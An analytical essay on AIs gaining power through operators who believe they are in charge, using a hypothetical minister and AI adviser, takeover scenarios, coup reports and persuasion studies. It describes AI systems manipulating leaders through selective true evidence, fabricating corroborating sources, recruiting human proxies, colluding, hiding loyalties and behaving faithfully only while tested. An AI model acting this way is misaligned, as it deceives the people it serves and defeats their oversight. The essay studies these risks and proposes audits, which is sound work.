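# Humans who believe they direct an AI while serving its aims

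## What it means to serve an AI while believing one directs it

An AI might gain power through people if enough of them took its advice, accepted its money or believed what it told them. This would be possible even if the AI could not copy itself onto other computers, break into networks or run machines, as AIs usually do in stories about AI taking power. The people involved might not feel they had given anything up. They could hold the passwords, sign the orders and think of the AI as a capable tool while their work kept advancing its aims. The idea only partly fits either of two better-known worries in AI safety, that people will use AI to do harm and that AI systems will escape human control. Nobody has confirmed a real case, though there is evidence about several parts of the idea.

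### The minister and her adviser

A health minister might sign every decision her ministry makes while an AI adviser prepares the papers. For each decision, the adviser drafts three options, ranks them, and summarizes the objections from hospitals, unions and the treasury on one page. The minister reads the page, sometimes asks for a fourth option, occasionally picks the second-ranked one, and signs. She can rewrite the adviser's instructions whenever she likes and could have it switched off the same day.

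In her first year the minister wants to save money, and the option at the top of the list tends to be the one that moves more of the ministry's work onto the AI adviser, because that is cheapest. After an election she cares about waiting times instead, and the top option still tends to move work onto the adviser, now because that is fastest. Every figure in the papers is correct. After three years the adviser handles purchasing, staffing and forecasts, and the minister would sincerely say that she decided all of it.

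The minister is the adviser's *operator*, the person or organisation that sets an AI's task and has the formal right to instruct, correct or stop it. She is also a *human intermediary*, a person whose actions carry out what an AI's output steers towards. The civil servant who moves the purchasing contracts is an intermediary too, but has no say over the adviser and doesn't believe otherwise. The minister has both roles but knows only that she is the operator.

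*The AI's aim* here is to be handed more work. An AI's aim is an outcome that its behaviour keeps pushing towards even when its operator's goals change. The term doesn't imply that the AI is conscious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses "goal" in a similar way, in the sense that a company "wants" profit, and applies it to any AI whose behaviour is goal-directed enough. The election matters to the story because nobody could have told during the first year whether the adviser was saving money or gathering work to itself, since either kind of adviser would have recommended the same things.

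Now suppose the minister tells the adviser to find respectable reasons for closing hospitals in districts that voted against her, and it finds them. That is *misuse*, harm that the people using the AI wanted. The drift of work towards the adviser is *misalignment*, an AI's pursuit of an outcome that its makers and operators did not want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), separates the two by whether the user or the AI has bad intent. It defines an AI "knowingly" causing harm broadly enough to include a learned bias, so the adviser can be misaligned without plotting anything. It also warns that real cases can mix the categories, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

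Unlike such a recruit, the minister in the original story carries out the acts with no bad intent. In either version, an outsider would see a minister signing papers that an AI drafted, which is a large part of why misuse and misalignment are hard to tell apart.

### Holding the right to decide and getting one's way

The minister's signature, veto and power to switch off the adviser give her *formal control*, the recognised right to decide. *Effective control* is the ability to make outcomes follow one's own aims, whether or not one holds that right. Chin and colleagues define control in much the same way, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

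Two of their observations apply to her. Control comes in levels, so she may get the shorter waiting times she asked for and still have lost control of how the ministry runs. A person can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If the ministry were so tangled in automated paperwork that nobody's aims prevailed, the minister would be powerless, but no AI would be secretly in charge. Showing that she has lost effective control is therefore not enough to show that the adviser has it, and political theorists and lawyers have more precise tests for whose power is at work.

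Someone with the right to decide can use it only under certain conditions. Those listed in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) are enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop what is happening. The minister meets none of them. Her information about objections is a single page, which the adviser wrote. With forty papers a day, she has a few minutes for each. The off switch still works, but after three years, turning the adviser off would also stop the hospitals' purchasing, so she can't reasonably use it. The adviser doesn't need the power to sign decisions itself. In the mathematical model in Gans's *AI as Strategist* (2025), an AI strategist needs less formal authority exactly where its analysis is better.

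*Reliance* is the share of a person's decisions that follow the AI's advice without an independent judgement. If the minister signs the top option on 90 papers out of 100, and had formed no view of her own on 60 of those, her reliance is 60 per cent, because on the other 30 her own judgement agreed with the adviser's. Researchers study reliance using similar roles. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a set-up in which the AI is the "advisor" and a human "judge" makes the decision.

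High reliance isn't bad in itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" only for accepting incorrect advice, and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Those definitions suit tasks with a known correct answer, such as reading a scan, but they would miss the problem in the ministry. Each option at the top of the list is defensible, so a test that counted the wrong answers the minister accepted would find none. The tilt shows up only across many decisions.

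### Persuasion, payment and advice

An AI's output can lead to human action through persuasion, payment or advice. *Persuasion* changes what a person believes or wants. In July 2026, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent under test there used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project, who was not its operator, to approve malicious code, but failed. *Payment* gives a person money to act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an agent can hire someone through a job platform such as Upwork, or through RentAHuman, a site set up for the purpose, to drive a car or move an object. *Advice* answers a question the person asked and leaves the choice with them, as the minister's papers do.

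Advice and persuasion overlap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts as persuasion any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, which includes most advice. Within persuasion, it distinguishes manipulation, which subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, from rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and has transparent goals. The adviser's papers have features of both, because their evidence would withstand any scrutiny the minister gave it, but the goal behind the selection is hidden.

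Advice also preserves people's false belief that they are in charge better than any other channel of influence. People who take money know that someone is paying them, and people can usually tell when someone is arguing with them. But the minister asked for the paper and chose from it herself, so she could believe that she was in charge.

The adviser does not have to lie either. Suppose twelve true facts bear on a choice between two options, six on each side, and each fact is strong enough to double the odds in favour of its side. Someone who weighed all twelve would end up at even odds. But suppose the adviser's summary has room for only five, and it includes four facts for the first option and one for the second. A reader who weighs those five and forgets the rest doubles the odds four times and halves them once, which leaves her at eight to one, or 89 per cent confidence, in favour of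 the first option.

The published work closest to the minister's story is an essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, about a busy politician whose AI turns them against a longtime human adviser. The AI fabricates evidence, but the essay tentatively suggests that highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest would often be enough, a point it admits it doesn't defend very strongly. Its argument about trust is stronger. The politician has followed the AI's surprising advice before and done well by it, and once ignored a warning at a cost of $40 million. The false claim looks like the earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true, so the politician has no particular reason to check it.

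Experiments give the point about selection firmer support, within limits. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined which part of a conversation with an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was told to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence lowered it by 3.8 points. Most of the effect therefore came from the facts, although in this study they led people away from conspiracy theories.

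Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one arm of each study, the researchers instructed the model to argue that the theory was true, and belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also instructed it to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose, but by 4.55 points. They describe the remaining persuasion as paltering, the use of true statements to mislead.

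That is a drop of roughly two-thirds, so having to make only accurate claims is a real handicap for someone promoting a falsehood. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model, once held to accurate material, ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it retained 64 per cent of the original effect. Even under the constraint, about 6 per cent of the claims it made for the theories were plainly false. How far this applies to the ministry is a matter of judgement, but the handicap should be smaller there, because two defensible ways of running a hospital each have plenty of good facts in their favour, while nine in ten of the theories in these studies were false and had few.

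The order in which people see information can influence them, as can its selection. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged products from Amazon pages that presented the reviews and an AI summary of them in varying order. The summary swayed people more when they saw it first. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, which is mildly encouraging for a minister who goes back and reads the original objections. These were low-stakes choices about products such as dog leads and bin bags, and some of the summaries were deliberately false, so the study is evidence about the effect of order but not of honest selection.

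### Where the case sits among its neighbours

Two questions separate the minister's situation from others that resemble it.

| | The outcome serves the person's aims | The outcome serves the AI's aim |
|---|---|---|
| **The person believes they are in charge** | The user of a faithful assistant; the ordinary misuser | The case studied here: the minister and her adviser |
| **The person does not believe they are in charge** | Someone who lets an AI run their diary and is well served by it | Someone who knowingly works for an AI |

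The user of a faithful assistant and the misuser share a cell because both get what they want from the AI, though they want different things. People who knowingly work for an AI are rarer than they may seem. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) documents workplaces where an AI system acts as a manager and staff follow its output by default. Those workers know they are following a machine, but an employer put it there, and the outcome may serve the employer well.

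The table also leaves out the outcome that serves a hidden third party. An AI with a *secret loyalty* is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its apparent operator, and *AI-enabled coups* compares such a system to a human spy. If the adviser's manufacturer had built in the preference for handing over work, the minister would be just as mistaken about who was in control, but the power would be going to people rather than to the AI.

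### What has to be true at once

For the minister to serve an AI while believing she directs it, the AI must have a stable aim, her actions must advance that aim, and she must be wrong about who directs whom.

The stable aim is the hardest of these to establish. A ranking that stays the same when the goal changes, as it did after the election, is the kind of evidence to look for. But it can mislead, because handing work to the adviser may really have been both cheapest and fastest. Researchers also disagree about whether goal-directedness can be measured. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it can't be measured objectively, because behavioural tests depend on prior assumptions about what a goal is, and probes of a model's internals depend on how one interprets its internal states. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language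 Model Agents* (2026) is less sceptical but points out that a system with misaligned objectives may look competent and helpful, since good behaviour is useful to it too. It also describes current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI as limited and often anecdotal. The persuasion experiments show that an AI's output can change people's minds, but they don't help here, because researchers told GPT-4o which way to argue.

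It is easier to imagine a person's acts advancing the AI's aim. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) expect that a highly capable AI without advanced robots of its own would probably act on the physical world through humans or simpler remote-controlled machines. A person's act can be as small as a signature, as long as it has some effect.

The false belief has to be about who is steering. The minister is right that she signs, that she may refuse and that the adviser must obey a new instruction, but she is wrong about where the direction of three years of decisions came from. If she noticed the pattern and carried on because she liked the results, she would no longer be deceived, and her case would belong elsewhere in the table.

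Neither bad advice nor heavy reliance is enough to meet these conditions. An adviser that misreads a column of figures and recommends a useless drug may do great harm with no aim behind it, and Shah and colleagues would class that as a mistake, separate from both misuse and misalignment. A minister who signs all hundred papers unread depends completely on her adviser, but if the rankings reverse whenever her goals do, she is careless but still directing it.

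## Scenarios in which an AI gains power through its operators

There is no confirmed case of an AI gaining power through humans, so people who worry about it have mostly written stories. A story can't show that something will happen, but it sets out a chain of steps, which usually depends on one premise more than the rest. Nearly all of these stories assume that the AI has a stable aim, which was the hardest thing to establish in the minister's case. They focus on whether people's acts would advance that aim and whether those people would know.

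### Allies and hired hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the best-known early version of this scenario. It lists six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take over, including social manipulation, hacking and strategy. An AI that was good enough at social manipulation could recruit human supporters and persuade governments to adopt the policies it favoured. In Bostrom's story the AI improves itself, then prepares in secret while it still appears cooperative, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. It needs people most while it is preparing, when it has plans but no physical means of carrying them out. The scenario depends on the AI being much more capable than people, because an AI that was only as persuasive as a good lobbyist would meet the same resistance as one.

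Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* tries to explain how AIs could gain power without being cleverer than capable people. The computers that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Some copies recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment. They give the allies inventions and ways of making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property, so the AIs end up with a base that legally belongs to humans. The argument depends on the copies working together towards a shared aim, because copies with conflicting aims would only be a very large workforce.

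An ally who accepted one of the sincere promises would have formal control of the property and would know whom it served. Some of the helpers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also know that they are working for an AI. The book's central story follows a fictional AI named Sable, which escapes its makers' control, acquires money and uses people for whatever it can't do itself. As with Bostrom, the story depends on Sable being far more capable than anyone who opposes it. The helpers who don't know they are working for an AI never thought they were in charge, so they don't make the minister's mistake.

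Otto Barten records an objection that applies to all three stories: intelligence needs society's help to become powerful, and society will help only an intelligence that serves it. Barten thinks the objection is weaker where a takeover starts inside an AI company or a government, because some humans there are already cooperating. Operators already cooperate in this way. An AI that works through a minister doesn't have to win over the hospitals, the unions or the treasury, because they already follow the minister's signed orders.

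### When the managers are human too

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a post about persuasion tools, which are AI systems built to change people's minds. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical, very persuasive AI that talks people into conquering the world for it. The soldiers, commanders, researchers and people who manage the money are all human, so to an observer, one group of humans would seem to be defeating the others. According to the comment, this would still be an AI takeover because the humans are doing what the AI wants.

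The same comment then describes a scenario in which the AI has no goals of its own. As a joke, some people program a persuasion tool to promote a worthless cause and try it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it so that their new enthusiasm won't fade. According to the comment, nobody is likely to do this with a silly cause, but people may well use such tools to strengthen their belief in an ideology they already hold. An effect of a few percentage points might be enough to matter across a whole society.

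It is doubtful that an AI has taken over in this second version, and the comment describes it as a non-central case. If the users had typed in a different cause, the tool would have promoted that one instead, so it has no aim that persists when its operators' goals change. The users have lost control of their own beliefs to something they chose in passing, which may be a disaster, but no AI has gained power from it. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues with moderate confidence that powerful persuasion matters for catastrophic risk from AI, but similarly leaves open whether to classify it as a separate threat, as one example of the difficulty of alignment, or as a general change in the world over a decade or two.

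### How persuasive the AI would have to be

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a goal-directed AI wouldn't need extraordinary persuasive ability to take power through people, because humans with human powers of persuasion have already taken over countries. An AI could pick ambitious people and help them do the same. It would support many of these proxies at once, wait for a crisis or help cause one, and give more support to those who were making progress. A proxy who gained a dictator's powers could order the construction of whatever the AI needed to operate without people. According to the post, an AI would probably find quicker routes, and the scenario is meant as a lower bound on how much persuasion a takeover would need.

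An AI's chance of gaining power this way depends heavily on supporting many proxies. If each of a hundred proxies had an independent 2 per cent chance of taking power, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But if each also had an independent 5 per cent chance of realising who was behind the help and telling the world, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one did so. These numbers are only illustrative, but supporting many proxies seems to help the AI only if they rarely find out or don't usually mind.

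The post answers several objections about history. One is that power resembles an efficient market, in which people notice unusual moves and push back. The post replies that revolutions are common and that political geniuses have overcome such resistance in troubled times. Another objection is that people like Lenin were lucky. The post grants that luck matters, but notes that dictators tend to have had an unusually strong and explicit desire for power, which would be odd if luck explained everything. It adds that an AI could fail for years before an opportunity came, as Lenin did.

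These are reasonable answers to whether a person can take over a country. The scenario also requires whoever backs that person to stay in control afterwards, and two historical cases suggest that this is harder. Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 and expected to control him while serving as vice-chancellor, but he had lost that office by the summer of 1934. The German government helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917 and got the peace it wanted, but it gained no lasting control over him. An AI might do better if the new ruler still needed it. According to the post, AI surveillance is likely to help future dictators keep their subordinates in line. A ruler who depended on an AI for that would find it hard to get rid of the AI.

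A commenter under the post doubts that superhuman persuasion will arrive soon. The commenter argues that persuasion has long affected human reproduction, so evolution has probably made humans good at it, more so than at mathematics. Training an AI to persuade may also be slow, because the results take a long time to come in. The commenter concedes that AIs already produce good legal arguments and persuasive posts in online debates. Others reply that these are structured, reasoned exchanges, and that a cult leader such as Charles Manson relied more on drugs and power games than on arguments.

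Another comment describes an AI that is likeable and not especially clever. Several talented people become attached to it, and it gives them a reason to cooperate and trust one another. They then persuade a politician to support it, improve its abilities or discredit its critics, perhaps without being asked. They would feel entirely free, so it is easy to explain why they wrongly believe they direct the AI. It is harder to say that they serve its aims, because if it never pushed for any of this, they would be serving their own idea of what it deserved.

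According to the post, an AI would probably target the head of an AI company first. Such people rose to their positions partly because they expected AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are biased in favour of things they helped to make. Through the company, an AI would have access to software that writes code for much of the world and chats with close to a billion people. The head of the company is also the operator with the most authority over the AI, which makes this scenario much closer to the minister's case than the one with would-be dictators is.

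One commenter asks what an AI would do with its power if it still couldn't run civilisation without people, and how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing their own values on everyone. Someone suggests in reply that the AI would convince people that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. They add that the first two steps would probably also happen if alignment really had been solved. The executive's actions before the takeover therefore wouldn't reveal whose aims the executive was serving.

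### The adviser who is usually right

AI 2027, a story-form forecast that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings, and in the darker one an AI gains power by giving advice. The leading American AI company finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, but a committee of executives and officials keeps using it because a Chinese competitor is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to share its aims, and the new system becomes an adviser to the company's leaders and to the government. Its advice is so good that they come to depend on it and favour giving the AI more to do. They keep their positions until the AI no longer needs people, and then it kills them.

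The committee's decision largely determines the outcome in this story. Fear of the competitor makes it seem reckless to distrust the AI, and after the decision the humans have few chances to recover. In the other ending, the committee slows down and switches to systems that its researchers can understand better. Leaders still rely heavily on AI advice in that ending, but the advice serves them. The meetings would look much the same to an observer in both endings.

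The fullest account of how such trust might work is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (January 2026), which grew out of tabletop exercises by AI 2027's creators. Players must decide how persuasive AIs are once AIs outperform people at every remote job and have made AI research a hundred times faster. The essay argues that most players guess too low because they picture the AI as a salesman, whereas a leader will usually benefit from believing it.

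Distrusting the AI occasionally leads to expensive mistakes, like the politician's $40 million one. It also continually slows leaders down, because they have to check everything, so people who trust the AI tend to get ahead of those who doubt it. The AI also controls much of what the leader sees, because it summarises documents and decides which messages deserve attention. When the politician asks for evidence that the longtime human adviser is loyal after all, the AI supplies the weakest available.

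Six sources also seem to support the AI's accusation independently, but all six trace back in some way to that same AI. For example, the chief of staff mentions that the human adviser has hardly been in the office and has been leaving work to an AI. A think-tank report criticizes the adviser's record on foreign policy, and emails from constituents call for action on the issue that the adviser said to ignore.

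Suppose the politician initially thinks the odds are 20 to 1 against the adviser being disloyal, and that each source is twice as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. Six independent sources would multiply the odds of disloyalty by 64 and leave the politician 76 per cent sure of it. If all six repeat a single source, they should only double the odds, which leaves the politician 9 per cent sure. The politician could judge the strength of each source correctly and still be far too confident in the accusation by assuming that the sources were independent.

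The essay predicts that an AI could convince most people of something "slightly crazy", such as the disloyalty of a trusted colleague, though not that one plus one is three, and argues that this would be enough. The AI would also need to succeed only occasionally, on particular decisions, while the humans may have to be vigilant all the time. The essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI is trying hard to spread certain falsehoods, that training doesn't easily remove the tendency, and that different AIs collude. If those assumptions are wrong, people's habit of trusting the AI would be sensible.

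### Reasons to think the adviser would fail

There is already some evidence that governments will adopt AI quickly enough for these scenarios to matter. Jacobs, in *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight*, reports that Ulf Kristersson often asks chatbots what others have done and whether to think the complete opposite. The essay mentions that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced in January 2026 that the Grok model would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. These examples show that AI has reached people with power, but not that those people defer to it, since someone who wants a second opinion presumably already has a view of their own.

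People also resist beliefs that would hurt them. The essay argues, however, that beliefs follow incentives, and that an AI that is right about most things gives everyone a strong incentive to believe it in general. The AI can also present almost any request as good for the politician's re-election, or fit it to what the politician already thinks. It would have the most trouble persuading officials who habitually check claims for their own sake, but according to the essay, most officials probably don't.

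The essay's historical example is the tobacco executives who kept maintaining that smoking was safe, which shows that people can resist a great deal of correct evidence. However, the executives profited from that belief, so the example also suggests that an AI would struggle to convince a leader of a claim that threatened the leader's income or position. The accusation against the longtime adviser is convenient for the AI because the politician would lose fairly little by believing it. It would be harder to persuade a minister to abolish her own ministry.

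A rival AI might expose the lie, but it would have to want to, be in a position to notice the lie, and have the leader's attention. Even then, the leader might put the disagreement down to the kind of mistake AIs sometimes make, trust one of the AIs more than before, or stop trusting either and fall behind competitors who still trust theirs. The essay expresses hope for procedures that would let AIs argue against each other and still produce useful answers. It also suggests that governments avoid giving all the copies of one AI a large shared memory, so that the copies would find it harder to coordinate what they tell different people.

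Rivalry has not always protected the people caught between rivals. The European colonial powers fought one another for centuries, and many rulers who tried to play them off against each other lost their independence anyway. Still, it is harder for an AI to maintain a lie under questioning by a hostile and equally capable AI than to deceive a busy politician, so the objection is a good one wherever someone has set up that questioning.

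A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objects that human technical advisers are often misaligned too. They exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This causes problems but hasn't been fatal to democracies. The commenter expects AI advisers to be similar, unless the situation becomes so strange that leaders can't understand it, even with help from advisers who disagree with one another, and have to defer on nearly everything.

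The reply in that exchange gives two differences between human and AI advisers. First, a misaligned human adviser had trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, whereas the same AI might advise all of them. Second, human leaders still did most of the important thinking about whether advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain. An AI that handles a leader's reading, scheduling and analysis could take over much of that thinking.

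The two sides disagreed less than it had seemed, because the critic had been thinking of roughly the middle generation of systems in AI 2027, while the essay was about the later ones. The critic agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to the later systems on every question of strategy, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word because the temptation comes from the AI's competence. This seems right, and it fits the case of the minister, whose adviser never argued with her. If deference is the real danger, tests of how well an AI can argue would miss much of it.

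The critic also asked what catastrophic thing an AI would convince people of that human advisers couldn't have. The reply offered no specific guesses, but suggested that many decisions might be harmless individually and catastrophic together. This doesn't explain how bad advice would lead to a loss of power. The minister's purchasing contracts illustrate one way it could happen, but a made-up ministry can't show how often decisions would add up like that in a real one.

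### The usurper's predicament

Someone planning to overthrow the government can ask far fewer people to check an AI's proposals than an elected leader can. *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, is mainly about a small group using AI to seize a country, which would be misuse. It also compares such a coup with an AI takeover and finds the two very similar. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In a coup, the power goes to the small group that controls the AI, while in a takeover the AI is misaligned and keeps the power itself.

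On this account, the coup is possible because AI removes a limit on rulers. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that obey one person could replace them. The argument depends on the systems really obeying that person. The more the state relies on them, the fewer people remain who could step in if the systems disobeyed.

The report illustrates the danger with a story about Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project in 2030 and has replaced his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. The military deploys those systems, and Reeves eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The story presents Reeves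 as in control, but the adviser thought of the plan and nobody independent examined it. If the adviser had been using Reeves, almost every event in the story could have happened the same way.

In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter supposes that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent one. A coup would then lose 10 per cent of the future's value, while without a coup there would be some risk of losing nearly all of it. On these assumptions, anyone who put that risk above 10 per cent should welcome the coup.

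Lukas Finnveden, who wrote the report with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, replied that human takeovers would mostly happen in worlds where AIs weren't going to take over. Usurpers have to trust their AIs in order to seize power, and they can't easily use humans to control the AIs because most humans oppose the takeover. A misaligned AI could therefore very easily take the power for itself. If the AI hands the power to the usurper instead, alignment was probably going well.

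Another participant wasn't convinced by that last step, arguing that if an AI found it convenient to take over the United States through humans, it might find them useful for some time afterwards. Finnveden agreed, and said this raised a question of definition. The AIs might be almost certain to gain control eventually, and be using human leaders "who believe themselves to be in charge" only because that was convenient for international politics. This could be called a human takeover or an AI takeover, but Finnveden thought the practical implications would be the same.

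How much we can learn about an AI's loyalty from a successful coup depends on how patient a disloyal AI would be. Suppose loyal and disloyal AIs are equally likely beforehand. If every disloyal AI would push the leader aside at once, a leader still in office would prove that the AI was loyal. But if four out of five disloyal AIs would keep the leader for a while, seeing the leader still in office lowers the chance that the AI is disloyal only from 50 to 44 per cent. The leader's own confidence adds little evidence, since the leader would feel in charge whether or not the AI was loyal.

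According to another comment in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion, a misaligned AI might get into this position through divide and rule, offering greedy people chances to increase their power and gaining influence itself each time. The comment compares this to the conquistadors. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state whose leaders had their own reasons for fighting an old enemy. After the victory, Tlaxcala itself came under Spanish rule.

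On this view, reducing the risk of coups would usually reduce the risk of AI takeover too. Someone attempting a coup might train AIs to hide their loyalties, deploy them without safeguards, or carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Rules that stop people from seizing power illegitimately would leave a misaligned AI with fewer ambitious people to help. Audits of what an AI is really disposed to do would hinder both the usurper and the AI. The comment includes one exception, offered as a guess: putting all advanced AI development into one central project would lower the risk from misaligned AI but make a coup more likely.

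### Losing influence without a planner

People could also lose power without any AI trying to take it. The Washington Times (2025) describes three scenarios from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In the first, a bad actor misuses AI, and in the second, a rogue AI takes over. In the third, society comes to rely on AI systems that it can't really understand and drifts in a strange direction, though nobody means any harm. Altman said that people were working to prevent the first two, but he offered no similar reassurance about the third.

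*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that competition could cause this kind of drift. Companies and governments serve people partly because of laws and votes, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper than humans at more kinds of work, institutions that use it outcompete those that don't. Institutions that rely on AI need people less, and so have less reason to look after them. Changes in one part of society also speed up changes elsewhere. For example, companies that have grown rich through automation can use their money to influence the law.

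The argument depends on the claim that institutions have served people largely because they needed people. If voting and ownership are enough by themselves to keep governments and companies serving people, then people could stop working and remain in charge. The paper casts doubt on this because people's economic and political usefulness has always backed those rights, and nobody knows how well they would work without it. Making every AI faithful to its operator would not be enough either, since each company could get exactly what it asked for while people in general lost their influence.

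Competitive pressure, rather than the adviser's own aim, could explain why the minister's work kept moving to the adviser. A ministry under pressure to be cheap and fast might hand its work to an AI even if the AI had no such aim, and so might every other ministry. If the adviser's preference for being given more work was behind the rankings, removing that preference would stop the contracts from moving. If competition was the cause, they would keep moving, and no AI would have been secretly directing the minister.

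## Whose power it is: tests from political theory and law

Some political theorists would say the right test of who has power in the ministry is whether the contracts would still have moved if the adviser had no preference for more work. Others would ask what the minister could do if she tried, or whether the adviser had shaped what she wanted, and they would reach different verdicts about the same three years of papers. Judges have had to settle narrower versions of the question, because people ran companies and committed crimes through others long before AI advisers existed.

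### The politician and the expert

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought ministers were at a disadvantage against their own officials. His posthumous *Economy and Society* compares a politician facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser 2021) describes the core of his model as a disciplined, professional body of public servants who follow rules and have specific competences. These officials know the files and the precedents and can keep that knowledge to themselves, while a minister may serve only from one election to the next. Weber thought even the Russian tsars could seldom achieve anything lasting that their officials disliked. He wrote that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance" (quoted in *Bureaucracy*, Beetham 1997).

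Economists study a similar difficulty as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this framework to AI. The agent may do things the principal can't see, or may have characteristics the principal couldn't assess beforehand. The minister has both problems. She doesn't see how the adviser picks the objections for its one-page summary, and she couldn't have learned from the first year what kind of adviser she had. LaCroix points out that hidden information can cause trouble even when both sides have the same incentives, so a bad result doesn't prove that the adviser had an aim of its own.

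Weber argued that a group, such as experts, isn't powerful just because it is indispensable, since societies that depended on slave labour didn't put the slaves in charge. He defined power as the chance of carrying out one's own will even against resistance. An expert who faithfully carries out a minister's will may be fully able to resist her and still not be the one who governs. Weber's account explains how an adviser could get its way without the minister noticing, but it offers no way to tell whether that has happened.

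### Changing one side's aims at a time

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined one person's power over another as how far the first can make the second act differently from how they would have acted anyway. This definition is hard to apply to the minister, who would say she agreed with nearly everything she signed. Jack Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) defines power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself, so power doesn't depend on orders or resistance. If courtiers lower a tax because they guess the king would like it, the king has power over the tax even though he never mentioned it.

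Nagel's definition leads to the *counterfactual test of control*, which is to ask whose aims would have changed the outcome if they had been different. Suppose the minister accepts 95 of 100 recommendations. She might do so because a faithful adviser has learned what she wants, or because a self-serving one writes convincing papers.

Suppose the minister had held the opposite aims. With the faithful adviser, 60 of her 100 decisions would have been different. The other 40 would have stayed the same because the law required them or any sensible minister would have made them. With the self-serving adviser, only 5 would have been different, perhaps the 5 on which she ignored its advice.

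The next step is to keep the minister's aims the same and reverse the adviser's. If the self-serving adviser had wanted less work instead of more, 55 decisions would have changed. The faithful adviser has no such aim, but it may have quirks, such as a slight bias towards long contracts. Reversing those would have changed 4 decisions.

| | Faithful adviser | Self-serving adviser | Adviser with no aim, under heavy cost pressure |
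|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendations the minister accepts** | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Decisions that change if her aims reverse** | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| **Decisions that change if the adviser's preferences reverse** | 4 | 55 | 4 |

The last column shows the ministry in which competition moves the contracts. Someone who varied only her aims would get 5 there, the same as with the self-serving adviser, and might blame an adviser that had only followed the budget.

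With human officials the test is only a thought experiment, because nobody can repeat three years of government with a different minister. With an AI adviser, someone could run part of it by giving a fresh copy the same files with a different statement of what the minister wants, and seeing which recommendations change. If the minister would go on accepting most of the recommendations, ten papers picked at random would nearly be enough to tell a faithful adviser from a self-serving one. Suspecting the adviser whenever fewer than three of the ten recommendations changed would wrongly accuse a faithful adviser about once in a hundred trials, and wrongly clear a self-serving one about as often.

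Reversing the adviser's aim is harder, because nobody knows in advance which preference to reverse, and retraining the system could change other things about it. An adviser that recognised the rerun as a test could also behave faithfully until the test was over. The alternative aims given to the minister should be ones that a real minister might hold, like the aim the minister in the story held after the election, because any adviser's recommendations would change if the minister wanted to close every hospital.

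### Power that nobody is using

Peter Morriss argues in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) that power is an ability, which people keep even when they aren't using it, much as a parked car keeps its top speed. He therefore objects to looking for power only in what actually happens. He also distinguishes a person's general abilities from their "ableness", which is what they can do in their actual circumstances. The minister has the general ability to have an adviser switched off, but she may lack the ableness to do so with this one now that the hospitals' purchasing runs through it.

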